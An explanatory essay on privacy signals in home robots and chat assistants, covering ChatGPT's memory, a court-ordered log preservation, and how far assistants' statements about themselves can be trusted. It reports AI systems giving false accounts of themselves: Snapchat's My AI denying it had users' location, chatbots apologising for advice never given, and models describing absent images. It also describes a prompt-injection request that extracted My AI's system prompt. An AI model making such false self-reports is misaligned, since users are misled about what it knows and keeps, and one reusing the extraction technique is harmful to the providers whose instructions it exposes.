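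The lawsuits over Siri and Google Assistant concerned an earlier step, the promise that the assistants would wait for a wake word. Customers alleged that the assistants had recorded them without one and that the companies had disclosed some of the recordings to others. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement that became public in January 2025, and Google agreed to pay $68 million a year later. Both denied wrongdoing. A light or on-screen animation may well have shown that an assistant was recording, but only to someone who was looking.

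Amazon's change in March 2025 was different because it made no signal false. A few Echo models in the United States had a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which turned speech into text on the device and sent Amazon only the text. Amazon removed the setting on March 28, saying that new AI features needed the processing power of its servers. Owners who had used it could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but their requests now sent audio to Amazon. The device's light would not have shown this change to owners or their guests. Amazon notified the affected customers by email, which guests would not have received.

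### Robots with eyes

A speaker's shape reveals little about what it can sense, but a robot's face seems to reveal much more, and people draw conclusions from it. *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) proposed "honest anthropomorphism" as one of five principles for protecting privacy around home robots. Under this principle, a robot's humanlike features should show people what it is actually doing. *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019) built on this by classifying dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms it can cause.

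A robot might close its eyelids when its owner starts to undress while a camera in its chest keeps filming. The robot has said nothing false, but the owner will probably conclude that it can't see, because a person with closed eyes can't. This is clearly hidden state deception if the maker designed it that way to gather footage. If the robot's only camera were behind the eyelids, closing them would cover it, and the movement would be one of the most trustworthy signals available. The owner can't tell the two cases apart by looking at the robot's face, because the difference depends on where all its cameras are.

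Suppose the robot uses the chest camera only to avoid walking into furniture and discards each picture at once. Its closed eyes would still falsely signal that it isn't sensing, though it wouldn't be recording. The owner might reasonably mind this less than a false signal about recording.

People can misunderstand what a robot perceives or records even when its designers have hidden nothing. Windl, Leusmann and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*, cite interviews in which people assumed that a humanoid robot's camera worked like human eyes and could not capture anything behind the robot. Language adds to the confusion because, as *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) points out, researchers often say a robot has "eyes" and can "see". The paper also suggests that humanlike features may leave people in experiments unaware that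 the robot is recording them.

Some of a robot's abilities have no human counterpart. *Block that metaphor* (Grossman, 2018), a column on a privacy law conference, mentions thermal sensors that can detect people through walls, an ability no facial expression would naturally convey. Grossman also reports a suggestion that the law should focus on abuse instead of dishonesty, since rules against unfair and deceptive business practices already exist. That would avoid arguments over whether a robot lies by closing an eyelid, but regulators would still have to decide which designs go too far, because so much product design aims to influence people's behaviour.

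Humanlike features can also falsely suggest that a robot perceives things. *Perception Is All You Need* (2026) describes a cardboard robot for children with painted eyes that seem to meet everyone's gaze at once. It has no camera, microphone or other sensor. A parent or teacher plays recorded stories through a speaker inside it, pausing when the child's attention drifts and resuming when it returns, so the robot appears to watch and wait. This design is excellent for privacy because the robot can't record anything. But the child may believe that it can see, and might rely on it to notice if something is wrong. Parents also have to trust the maker or take the robot apart to be sure it has no camera, since a version with a lens hidden in one pupil could look much the same.

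### Who else is watching

The adult in that example supplies the perception that the cardboard robot lacks. With some commercial robots, a company employee does something similar from a distance. When 1X opened orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it said that staff could, with the owner's approval, steer the robot through chores it had not yet learned. To do this, the operator needs the robot's cameras. A person in the room is most likely to ask whether someone is watching, but a camera light would look the same whether software or a stranger was using the pictures. An honest signal would have to show separately that a human operator was connected, and be visible to visitors as well as the owner.

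People may also see the footage long after the robot has finished its task. In December 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that contract workers hired to label pictures from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had shared some of them in private social media groups. One picture showed a woman on a toilet. iRobot said that these were special development robots, that the people testing them had agreed to provide data, and that each robot had a bright green sticker with a notice that it was recording video. People could correctly learn from the sticker that the robot was recording, but not that workers in another country would look at the pictures.

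In 2025 the security company Alias Robotics reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid robot was sending sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. A robot may have a legitimate reason to send data elsewhere. *Privacy at Home* (2020), a paper on technology for older people, notes that many social robots depend on other computers to process what their sensors pick up. In interviews described in the paper, nobody was completely comfortable with a robot recording information, but people tolerated it when the purpose was obvious. Makers therefore have a practical reason to announce such connections, because people can't recognise the purpose of a transfer they don't know about.

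### Eighty-six ways to show that a sensor is off

A robot can move, so it can show its state in ways a speaker can't. Windl and colleagues asked 22 people in three focus groups to invent signals for a home robot's camera, microphone and internet connection, and they came up with 86. In 33 of these, which the researchers call interventions, the robot physically prevents itself from sensing or connecting, for example by covering its lens or pulling out its microphone. The other 53 are awareness mechanisms, which only inform people, for example with a light, a spoken announcement or a hand gesture.

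The team then surveyed 1,720 people online. Each read a description of one signal and rated it on eight 100-point scales, including privacy, trust, how easy it was to understand and how disturbing it was. Statistical clustering put 80 of the 86 signals in one group, and the researchers concluded that most had scored about equally well. Eight of the ten best were interventions, including a cover over the camera and a detached microphone. People gave low ratings to a robot that covered its ears, faced a wall or parked against a pillow to block its microphone, probably because they doubted these would work. A robot that destroyed itself to protect its owner's privacy scored well for trust but was rated by far the most disturbing.

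The "about equally" result partly reflects the survey's design. With 86 signals and 1,720 people, each signal received only 20 ratings. People also disagreed widely: for a typical signal, the middle half of the privacy ratings spanned about 50 points. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 37 points and the standard error of each average about 8. Two signals would have to differ by about 23 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so real differences of 10 or 15 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

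The survey also could not test whether people would understand a signal without an explanation, because each description stated what the signal meant. In one of the ten best signals, for example, the robot crossed its arms to show that it was disconnected from the internet. Few visitors who saw a robot cross its arms would guess that it had gone offline, and a robot could make the same gesture while still connected. The ratings measure how much people like and trust a signal once they know its meaning. They are useful to a designer but do not show whether the signal is true.

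Several participants in the focus groups recognised this difference, saying that a light requires trust in the company, whereas a physical barrier works even if the company is untrustworthy. Some wanted to hide detached parts from the robot, or lock the robot in a box from outside, so that it could not reconnect itself. Others found the humanlike gestures absurd, and one imagined telling a robot with its hands over its eyes, "Just turn off your camera, dude!"

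In a separate survey of 90 people by the same team, concern about privacy rose as the imaginary robot gained the ability to move around and handle objects. People would therefore most want a physical barrier on the robots that worry them most. Such a robot can cover its lens between jobs, but it often needs its camera to fold the laundry or climb the stairs. While it works, the people around it have to rely on a light, a sound or a gesture. A sound can also reach someone in the next room before the robot enters.

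## Memory and logs in chat assistants and agents

People usually know when a chat assistant receives something, because they typed or attached it themselves, but seeing where it goes afterwards is much harder. No light comes on when an assistant stores a note or its provider keeps a copy, so users depend on notices, settings pages and help articles.

### Where one sentence can go

A nurse with a personal ChatGPT account might type, "I've had migraines since I started night shifts in Leeds." The table shows where that sentence can end up, based on OpenAI's current help articles.

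| Place | Who can see it | How long it lasts | Can the assistant read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The nurse, as the open chat | While the chat continues | Yes |
| Conversation list | The nurse | Until she deletes the chat | Yes in that chat, and in others through chat-history memory |
| Saved memory | The nurse, in her settings | Until she deletes the note | Yes, in later chats |
| Chat-history memory | The nurse sees a summary | It keeps changing; if she turns it off, OpenAI schedules deletion within 30 days | Yes, in later chats |
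| OpenAI's logs | Authorised staff and contractors | Usually up to 30 days after she deletes a chat or note | Not ordinarily |
| Safety or human review | Authorised staff and contractors | As long as security or legal duties require | Only in rare, high-risk situations |
| Backups | OpenAI | Up to 30 extra days for some business files | No |
| Training data | OpenAI and contractors who label data | No 30-day limit once OpenAI has cut the link to her account | Not as a record, though training changes the model |
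| Legal hold | A small legal and security team | Until the hold ends | No |

The assistant can usually draw on only the first four, so the sentence can remain in any of the other five after the assistant no longer remembers it.

OpenAI says its staff or contractors may read a chat for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user who has asked for support, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can opt out of only the last of these. The company logs this access and asks people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed.

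Removing the sentence takes several steps, because a saved note can outlast its chat, and if the nurse deletes only the note, ChatGPT may still find the fact in the old chat. OpenAI tells users to delete both and to check the memory summary, archived chats, saved files and connected apps. Turning memory off doesn't erase the old chats, so ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns it back on.

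With a work account, the employer may set its own retention policy, and by default OpenAI doesn't train its models on the content. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the newest form of memory is off unless an administrator allows it, and OpenAI warns that its health-privacy agreement with customers doesn't cover the feature.

### How memories reach the model

ChatGPT writes saved memories with an internal tool called "bio". When the model judges that something will be useful later, it sends the tool a short note, such as "User works night shifts", for the software to insert into later conversations.

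Chat-history memory, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in April 2025, doesn't depend on separate notes. At the time, ChatGPT seemed to maintain a long summary of old conversations, which the software inserted into the context window at the start of every new chat (Willison, 2025). *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* bases this description on an investigation by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Willison, a software developer, had previously guessed that ChatGPT searched old conversations when it needed them.

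Willison got ChatGPT to print its summary of him. It covered his technical interests, his cooking, his home town and his fondness for pelicans. It also contained facts he had never typed, including his phone's software version, the age of his account in weeks and the average length of his messages. According to one line, 25% of his recent messages were "good interaction quality" and 7% were bad.

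OpenAI replaced this design in June 2026, after finding that saved notes became outdated and eventually wrong. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads many past conversations and keeps rewriting ChatGPT's memories of a user. After a trip, for example, a memory that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a memory that they went. The new process makes memory more accurate, but it can also change a memory while the user is not using ChatGPT.

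### The Half Moon Bay sign

Shortly after ChatGPT gained chat-history memory, Willison gave it a photo of his dog and asked it to dress her in a pelican costume. The new picture included a large sign he hadn't asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", the California town where he lives. When he asked why the sign was there, ChatGPT replied that it matched the photo's setting and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before.

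ChatGPT had used a remembered location in a picture without telling the user, and he noticed only because it appeared in large letters. The picture also had a pelican flying in the background. Nobody could tell from the picture whether the pelican came from his costume request or from the stored fact that he likes pelicans.

In his other, more serious example, he gave a model an ambiguous photo of his neighbourhood to test whether it could work out the location. He then realised that it could have taken the answer from his earlier chats, and had to run the experiment again. Someone who didn't know about the memory would have credited the model with recognising the place, so an assistant that uses memory without saying so can mislead people about what it perceives.

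ChatGPT can now show "Sources" below an answer, listing past chats, saved notes, files or emails that contributed to it. Such a list might have explained the sign before Willison had to ask. But OpenAI cautions that Sources may not show everything that shaped a response, so an empty list doesn't prove that the assistant used no memory. Sources also disappear when a user shares the conversation through a link.

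Willison wanted to choose which old conversations could affect new ones. In August 2025 OpenAI released project-only memory, which keeps the chats in a project separate from all others. Willison had also found that archiving a conversation kept it from influencing later chats. This may no longer work, since OpenAI now tells users to remove unwanted information from archived chats too.

### Notices, summaries and temporary chats

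According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT began to display "Memory updated" in September 2024 when it saved something. Users could hover over the notice and open the full list of saved memories. Such a notice suits saved memories because ChatGPT writes each one at a particular moment, during a conversation the user is reading.

OpenAI's *Your year with ChatGPT* still says that ChatGPT tells users when it saves or updates a saved memory. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, tested this and found that the notice did not always appear. They don't report how many times they tried, so their test doesn't show how often a missing notice falsely signals that nothing was saved or updated.

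A notice of this kind is harder to design for a background process that keeps revising ChatGPT's memories. OpenAI's main signal is the memory summary, a page that users can read and correct. The page leaves out less relevant details, details OpenAI considers unsuitable for a summary, and details from sources it doesn't display individually. The nurse therefore can't conclude that ChatGPT has forgotten her migraines just because they aren't on the page.

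The older list of saved notes was better in this respect, at least for the notes themselves, because it itemised them. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 the summary had replaced the list as the default, but users could switch back. In practice, the summary has replaced the list for users who stay with the default, although a reply in the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* insisted that the two served different purposes and that the summary was not meant as a replacement.

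The summary has a button labelled "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but does not delete the source. A user who presses it and never sees the subject mentioned again may reasonably believe that the information has been deleted. The button could therefore mislead users about what is still stored, which a memory page should prevent.

OpenAI has also changed how temporary chats use memory. In 2024 it promised that they "won't use memory". They still don't create memories, but they can now read existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the conversation starts, and the user can't change that choice afterwards. Anyone who learned the feature in 2024 might still expect the assistant to have no information about them. Temporary chats also don't always stay temporary, because a user can save one as an ordinary chat, which ChatGPT may then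 use for memory.

### Who decides what ChatGPT remembers?

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined saved memories from ChatGPT users. They recruited 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their legal right to obtain their data from OpenAI and then donated it. The team searched the files for messages from the bio tool and found 2,050 memories from 65 of the participants. They then searched the user's message just before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that".

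Only 84 of the 2,050 memories, about 4%, followed such a request. ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted. A keyword search can miss requests phrased differently, such as "From now on, call me Sam", so the true share of unprompted memories is probably a little lower. Only a great many missed requests would change the conclusion.

Zaman and Hoque found nearly the same share in different countries. They collected 7,051 memory records from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and searched for requests in several languages, allowing for misspellings. ChatGPT had created 95.4% of the records without a request.

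OpenAI's help articles describe this behaviour inconsistently. The main article on memory says saved memories include details that ChatGPT saves as useful context, but *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* defines them as "details you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". Both studies suggest that about one memory in twenty fits that definition.

OpenAI also says that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the memories by the categories of European data protection law. It classed 28% as containing personal data and 7% (about 143 memories) as containing specially protected data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin. Even if all 84 requests had been for sensitive memories, users would not have asked for roughly 60 of the 143.

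That calculation depends on the model's labels. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 memories by hand, the model agreed with them only 74% of the time on average. OpenAI's wording is also weaker than a guarantee, because a model can still do something it was trained not to do. The findings are therefore good evidence that exceptions occur, but give only a rough idea of how many.

Zaman and Hoque's figure for health data is also uncertain. They report that 41% of the memory records disclosed health information, mostly an age, gender or occupation that users gave as background. But the language model that sorted the records also scored their privacy risk, and it gave 82% of them the lowest score, which the researchers reserved for records with no personal health data. Based on those scores, at most 18% of the records disclosed personal health data.

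Dash and colleagues also checked whether the memories were supported by what people had written. GPT-4o rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of those 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't see. Others were overconfident guesses. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted, "User likes Nirvana."

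The researchers classed 52% of the memories as describing a state of mind, most often a wish or goal. One memory recorded that a user feared failure when making big career decisions. A person who opens a memory page expecting a list of preferences may be surprised to find a description of their character.

Both studies cover the older saved notes. Repeating them for the newer system would be hard because, as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the files users can export from ChatGPT no longer contain memory entries. They also found no separate memory field in their own exports from Claude or Google's Gemini, so these percentages can't be applied to other assistants.

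### What users think memory is

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about how an assistant remembers. Their answers fell into four groups:

- Some thought that memory lasts only as long as one conversation. A few of them opened a new chat to make the assistant forget a bad instruction.
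- Some thought that the company adds conversations to the model's training data, so that personal details might reach other users.
- Some thought that the assistant summarises what people tell it and stores the important points separately.
- Many admitted that they didn't know. One of those who had never used the feature was an AI researcher.

The third group came closest to how ChatGPT's memory works. The first belief was once accurate, but someone who still holds it will expect a new chat to carry nothing over from earlier ones and may share more than they otherwise would. Memory and permission for OpenAI to train on chats are separate settings, and a user can turn off either one and leave the other on. Someone who holds the second belief confuses the two and might change the wrong one.

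Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds for *AI Never Forgets*. Most were unpleasantly surprised by what ChatGPT remembered about them. They thought of its memory as detailed, accurate and permanent. This overestimates it somewhat, since a user it remembers as a Nirvana fan, for example, may not be one.

Interviews with 38 people show that even regular users can be unaware of a feature that OpenAI documents at length, but they can't establish how common each belief is. Participants in both studies asked for a clearer view of what the assistant remembers and more control over it.

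### The case against showing everything

Some people who have built memory features think users don't really want to see everything these features store about them. Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin on early memory in Microsoft's Bing. Parakhin recalled that the team had planned to let users view and edit their profiles, but found users "ridiculously sensitive". Users whose profiles listed narcissistic tendencies would deny having them, and the team "had to hide it".

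*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) examines assistants that mention their memories to users. In the study, a language model played 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from US census data, who talked to an assistant over 80 sessions. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts. In a later session, the assistant assumes the user works shifts, and the user confirms this and adds a detail, which also goes into memory.

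With memory on, 38% of the assistant's responses carried forward something from an earlier session. After the opening message, simulated users revealed an exact attribute in 18.5% of their messages, compared with 12.1% when the assistant had no memory. When the researchers told the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes, how much could be inferred about users fell to about the no-memory level, and the answers kept most of their improvement in quality. Most of the evidence comes from simulated people, but a pilot with eight human participants produced results in the same direction.

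Visible memories can also reveal private information to people around the user. Zaman and Hoque note that families share devices, so a relative who picks up the phone could read a page that lists the user's depression or debts.

Finally, people might stop reading notices if they saw too many, though this is probably a small problem for saved memories. In Zaman and Hoque's data, only about 4% of conversations led to a saved memory. This may be an underestimate, because some conversations may have taken place before memory existed or while it was off, but even at twice that rate most chats would show no notice.

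Parakhin's experience can also support the opposite conclusion. Edit buttons exist so that users can correct descriptions they dispute. Hiding the profile stopped the complaints but kept the description, and the only person likely to correct it could no longer see it. The provider can also learn from users' offence which inferences they never agreed to. Willison disliked his dossier but was somewhat reassured by reading it, because his sillier conversations had distorted the summary less than he had feared.

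A sensible rule would be for providers not to store any judgement about a user that they are unwilling to show that user. This could exclude some useful notes. For example, an assistant that has noted that a user is easily discouraged might give kinder feedback, but the user might not enjoy reading the note. The assistant could instead store the preference, such as "prefers encouraging feedback", which would be almost as useful.

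The findings by Kaneko and colleagues are harder to address because their remedy makes memory less visible. Willison complained about exactly this kind of assistant, one that uses a fact without ever mentioning it. A separate list of sources may resolve this conflict, since users could check it when they wanted to without the conversation itself prompting them to say more. Nobody has yet shown that such a list avoids that effect.

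Another option is to warn people before their message reaches the provider. Dash and colleagues built a prototype that predicts what ChatGPT might remember from a message and suggests a less revealing version. For "I really need to quit smoking cannabis", it would suggest asking about strategies for quitting cannabis. More than 94% of the rewritten messages avoided linking the sensitive fact to the user. The warning helps only if the tool runs on the user's device, because otherwise another company receives the original message.

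### When "delete" didn't mean delete

For several months in 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence and argued that deleted chats might contain some of it.

In January 2025, the court in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. It asked whether the company could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws gave them that right. By May, it still had not told the court whether it would preserve these chats without an order. On May 13, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where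 a user's request or a privacy law required deletion.

The order also covered temporary chats (Willison, 2025) and material that businesses sent through OpenAI's programming interface. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing anything. Those last customers had the strongest protection because OpenAI had no records of their data to preserve.

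OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some people would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may be true, but the order also covered people who had deleted conversations about an illness or a divorce.

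When a user deleted a chat that summer, it disappeared from the conversation list at once, as usual, but OpenAI still had it. The company's standard promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days was literally accurate, because it had always made an exception for legal obligations. But that exception would cover a hold on one suspect's account as well as a hold on nearly every consumer's, and a reader couldn't tell which was in force. OpenAI published an explanation on June 5, 23 days after the order. Users could not reliably find out by asking ChatGPT, because it has no access to the preserved logs.

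The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI agreed to keep preserving new logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had identified, many of them news sites. It also had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If a user in Boston and a user in Leeds deleted similar chats on the same day in July 2025, OpenAI might therefore have had to keep only the Boston user's chat.

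OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the remaining data dates from April to September 2025. April is earlier than the order, presumably because chats that users deleted then were still awaiting removal in May. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the data, and that it will use the data only to meet legal obligations. In *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, Rijo reported in November 2026 that the parties to the lawsuit were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment.

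In July 2026 the publishers also asked the court to punish OpenAI for destroying conversation logs and hiding its ability to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, adds that an OpenAI engineer allegedly revealed a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations, which the company had assembled for its own use before the lawsuit began. If that is right, the exception for anonymised chats can cover a large number of conversations. Once OpenAI has unlinked a copy of a conversation from a user's account, the user can no longer delete that copy.

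### Agents that capture the screen

People choose every word they type, but an agent that operates a computer usually works from screenshots. Each screenshot can include whatever else is on the screen, such as a bank balance or a message from a colleague who isn't using the agent.

OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that can act on websites, in January 2025. AIChief's *OpenAI's Operator Retains Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days* reports that the company could keep Operator chats and screenshots for up to 90 days after a user deleted them, three times as long as ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI wanted the extra time to investigate misuse, which is a reasonable concern with a new product of this kind, but the screenshots are also more revealing than most chats.

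A longer retention period also means that the company holds more deleted material at any one time. If an agent takes *r* screenshots a day and the company keeps each for *T* days after deletion, the company holds about *r* × *T* deleted images. Suppose a user runs one 20-minute task a day and deletes each session as soon as it ends. If the agent takes a screenshot every five seconds, it produces 240 images a day. The company would hold about 7,200 deleted images with a 30-day limit and about 21,600 with a 90-day limit, while the user's history would be empty.

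According to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, a screenshot taken within a chat in the current desktop app follows the same rules as any other upload, and OpenAI stores uploaded files in the cloud, not on the user's Mac. Someone who sees the app capture a window on their own screen could easily assume that the image stays on their computer.

How long a file is kept depends on where it is stored. Some temporary files in business workspaces can expire after 48 hours. But a screenshot that ChatGPT saves to the user's Library, where it stores files, outlasts the chat, and memory can draw on Library files. A screenshot from a finished task, including any message in it that somebody else wrote, could therefore influence an unrelated answer months later.

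Connected apps raise the same problem even without a screenshot. With the user's permission, ChatGPT's memory can draw on Gmail, so if a friend emails the nurse about a pregnancy, that information may end up there. If the nurse disconnects Gmail, ChatGPT can't read new messages, but past conversations that used the old ones remain until she deletes them, and the friend gets no notice at any stage.

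## What an assistant's own statements about itself are based on

Asking an assistant what it can see or has kept is usually quicker than searching settings and help articles. But an assistant produces statements about itself the same way it produces any other statement, and it often cannot check them.

### Where the answer comes from

A language model's answer depends on what the model learned in training and what is in its context window, including the system prompt. It also depends partly on chance, because the software usually picks each word at random from the likely ones. The model has no connection to the provider's logs and cannot measure whether current is reaching a camera. If the software gives it a tool for looking up a setting, the model can report the setting only after the result enters the context window.

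In 2025, for example, a court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats. The order itself added nothing to ChatGPT's context window, so ChatGPT would have kept describing deletion the same way unless it searched the web or OpenAI rewrote its system prompt.

The false denial rate *d* and the false claim rate *c* show how little such an answer is worth. Suppose the context window is the same whether or not the provider is keeping a copy. The assistant is then equally likely to answer "no" in both cases:

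P(answers "no" | a copy is kept) = P(answers "no" | no copy is kept)

If an assistant always answers yes or no, and is equally likely to answer "no" whether or not a copy exists, its false denial rate *d* and false claim rate *c* add up to 1. An assistant that answers "no" 90% of the time has a false denial rate of 90% and a false claim rate of 10%. Training it to answer "yes" more often would lower the false denial rate and raise the false claim rate by the same amount. By Bayes' rule, a user who thought there was a 70% chance of a copy before asking should still think so after hearing "no".

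An assistant's answer can be more informative about a product's general policy, because the model may have learned from an accurate description of it, but such descriptions go out of date. A model that learned OpenAI's 2024 promise that temporary chats would not use memory could repeat it long after it stopped being true. The model may also have learned from descriptions of other companies' chatbots.

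Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that a model may describe its own capabilities slightly differently each time someone asks the same question. Contradictory answers can therefore show that the model is guessing. Consistent answers prove much less, since they could all repeat the same outdated text.

A question can also put a false claim into the context window. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the writer asks ChatGPT to revisit an invented conversation from the previous month, in which it had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive. An assistant that apologises for advice it never gave falsely implies that it remembers giving it.

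### Snapchat's My AI and the nearest McDonald's

In February 2023, Snap launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's language models, for paying Snapchat subscribers. In April it began offering the chatbot to all of Snapchat's 750 million monthly users. That month, Kahn and Robison (2023) reported in *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location* that the chatbot denied having access to information it had.

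David An, a software developer and student at the University of Illinois, asked My AI whether it knew his location. Each time it replied, "I do not have access to your location information", and invited him to share it. Screenshots viewed more than a million times on Twitter show My AI telling another user that it didn't know their location, then telling them where the nearest McDonald's was. *Fortune* (Kahn and Robison) produced similar conversations in its own tests.

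An also obtained My AI's system prompt by prompt injection, which means tricking a model into disregarding its instructions. He told it to ignore what had come before and print the first lines of its instructions. These showed that the model received the user's city and local time and was instructed not to mention the user's location "unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue". Thompson (2023) published a copy with the same instruction in *The Snapchat My AI prompt*.

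This evidence came from the chatbot itself, which is a slight weakness. But a model can copy text from its context window much more reliably than it can describe a server it has no access to. The two published versions agree about the location instruction, although they may share a source.

Snap first responded that My AI could give location-based answers to users who had let Snapchat use their location, and that an experimental chatbot would sometimes be wrong. On April 26, five days after the *Fortune* article, Snap published a fuller account, *An Explainer* (2023). It said that My AI collected no new location data and used only what people already shared with Snapchat. If someone asked for good Italian restaurants nearby, My AI could suggest places from Snap Map, the app's map. Snap had also updated My AI to make clear whether it was aware of a user's location.

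Even after the update, My AI could still falsely deny having a user's location. Snap warned that My AI might take a little time to lose access after a user stopped sharing their location, and The Washington Times (2023) noted that Snap did not say how long. A user who turned sharing off and immediately asked My AI whether it had their location could be told "no" while the system still had it.

"Location" is also ambiguous. Snap's *Privacy by Product* describes access to precise location, such as GPS data, as off by default, while Kahn and Robison report that My AI's description disclosed access to the user's city. An assistant that has the city but not the street should say so when asked whether it knows the user's location, because a user who hears a plain "no" will probably assume it has neither.

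### Why My AI denied it

The denial has at least three possible causes, which reflect differently on the model and on Snap.

| Possible cause | What the model had when it answered | An honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No location | "I can't see a location in this chat, but Snapchat may have one." |
| Instruction | The user's city and an instruction not to mention it without good reason | "Yes, I have been given your city." |
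| Data that arrives only on some requests | No location until someone asked about nearby places | "Not now, but I may receive it if you ask for somewhere nearby." |

If the cause was ignorance, the model's statement was accurate about its context window but false about the product. Snap would then be mostly responsible, for releasing a chatbot that lacked the facts to answer an obvious question. The model would still be at fault, to a lesser degree, for presenting a guess as fact.

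An's evidence points more towards the instruction, since the city was in the prompt. Kahn and Robison wrote that Snap seemed to have told the chatbot to deny having access, but the instruction An recovered does not tell it to do that. Staying quiet about a fact is different from denying it, and a direct question about location surely makes location relevant. Snap may only have wanted to stop My AI from unnerving people by bringing up their home town. Of the possible explanations, the instruction is the worst for honesty, because the model would have contradicted information in its own context window.

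The McDonald's answer suggests that some data also arrived on request. A model that knows only the city cannot reliably pick the nearest branch, so the software probably supplied map results when the user asked for a restaurant. If so, "I don't know where you are" could have been accurate at first and outdated a minute later, but "I do not have access" would have been wrong throughout, because information can be accessible before anyone looks it up.

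These causes could also have worked together. Telling them apart would require the full contents of the context window at the time of each denial, which Snap's explanation did not include.

Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told *Fortune* that calling My AI a liar was a misunderstanding, because lying requires intent and chatbots have none. But she thought it very reasonable to expect a chatbot to describe its privacy settings straightforwardly. Both points can be right, and Snap's update within days suggests that the problem was avoidable with existing technology.

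### Images that nobody supplied

Models also make the opposite error and claim to perceive things they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call it a mirage when a model describes, without expressing any doubt, an image that isn't there. Describing an imaginary detail in a real photo is a smaller mistake, because the model is right that there is a photo.

To measure how often this happens, the team wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them without images. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they answered as if they could see an image more than 60% of the time.

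Many of the answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd and read out a Texas number plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The scoring may somewhat overstate the problem. GPT-5 judged the answers and checked only whether they mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, so an answer that gave general information without describing an image could have counted as a mirage. The examples show that many answers were much worse than that.

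Text in the context window strongly affects whether a model notices that an image is missing. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", the rate at which most models failed to notice rose to between 90% and 100%. Models noticed missing images more often in the companies' ordinary apps than through the programming interfaces used in the main test, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message raised the failure rates in the apps to similar levels. The models usually accepted this false statement about their input.

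A failed upload could produce the same situation by accident. If a woman's photograph of her medicine label never arrived but the app still sent the model a note saying a picture was attached, the assistant might read out a dose from a label it had never seen. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that did not exist, 200 times for each of five image types, with a false note that one image was attached. Its diagnoses leaned heavily towards disease, with melanoma and a severe kind of heart attack among the most common.

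Users would have trouble catching these errors, because Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the descriptions models gave with and without an image. A correct answer doesn't prove that a model saw the image either. Across six standard tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the researchers removed the images. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions contained enough clues for it to answer without the X-rays.

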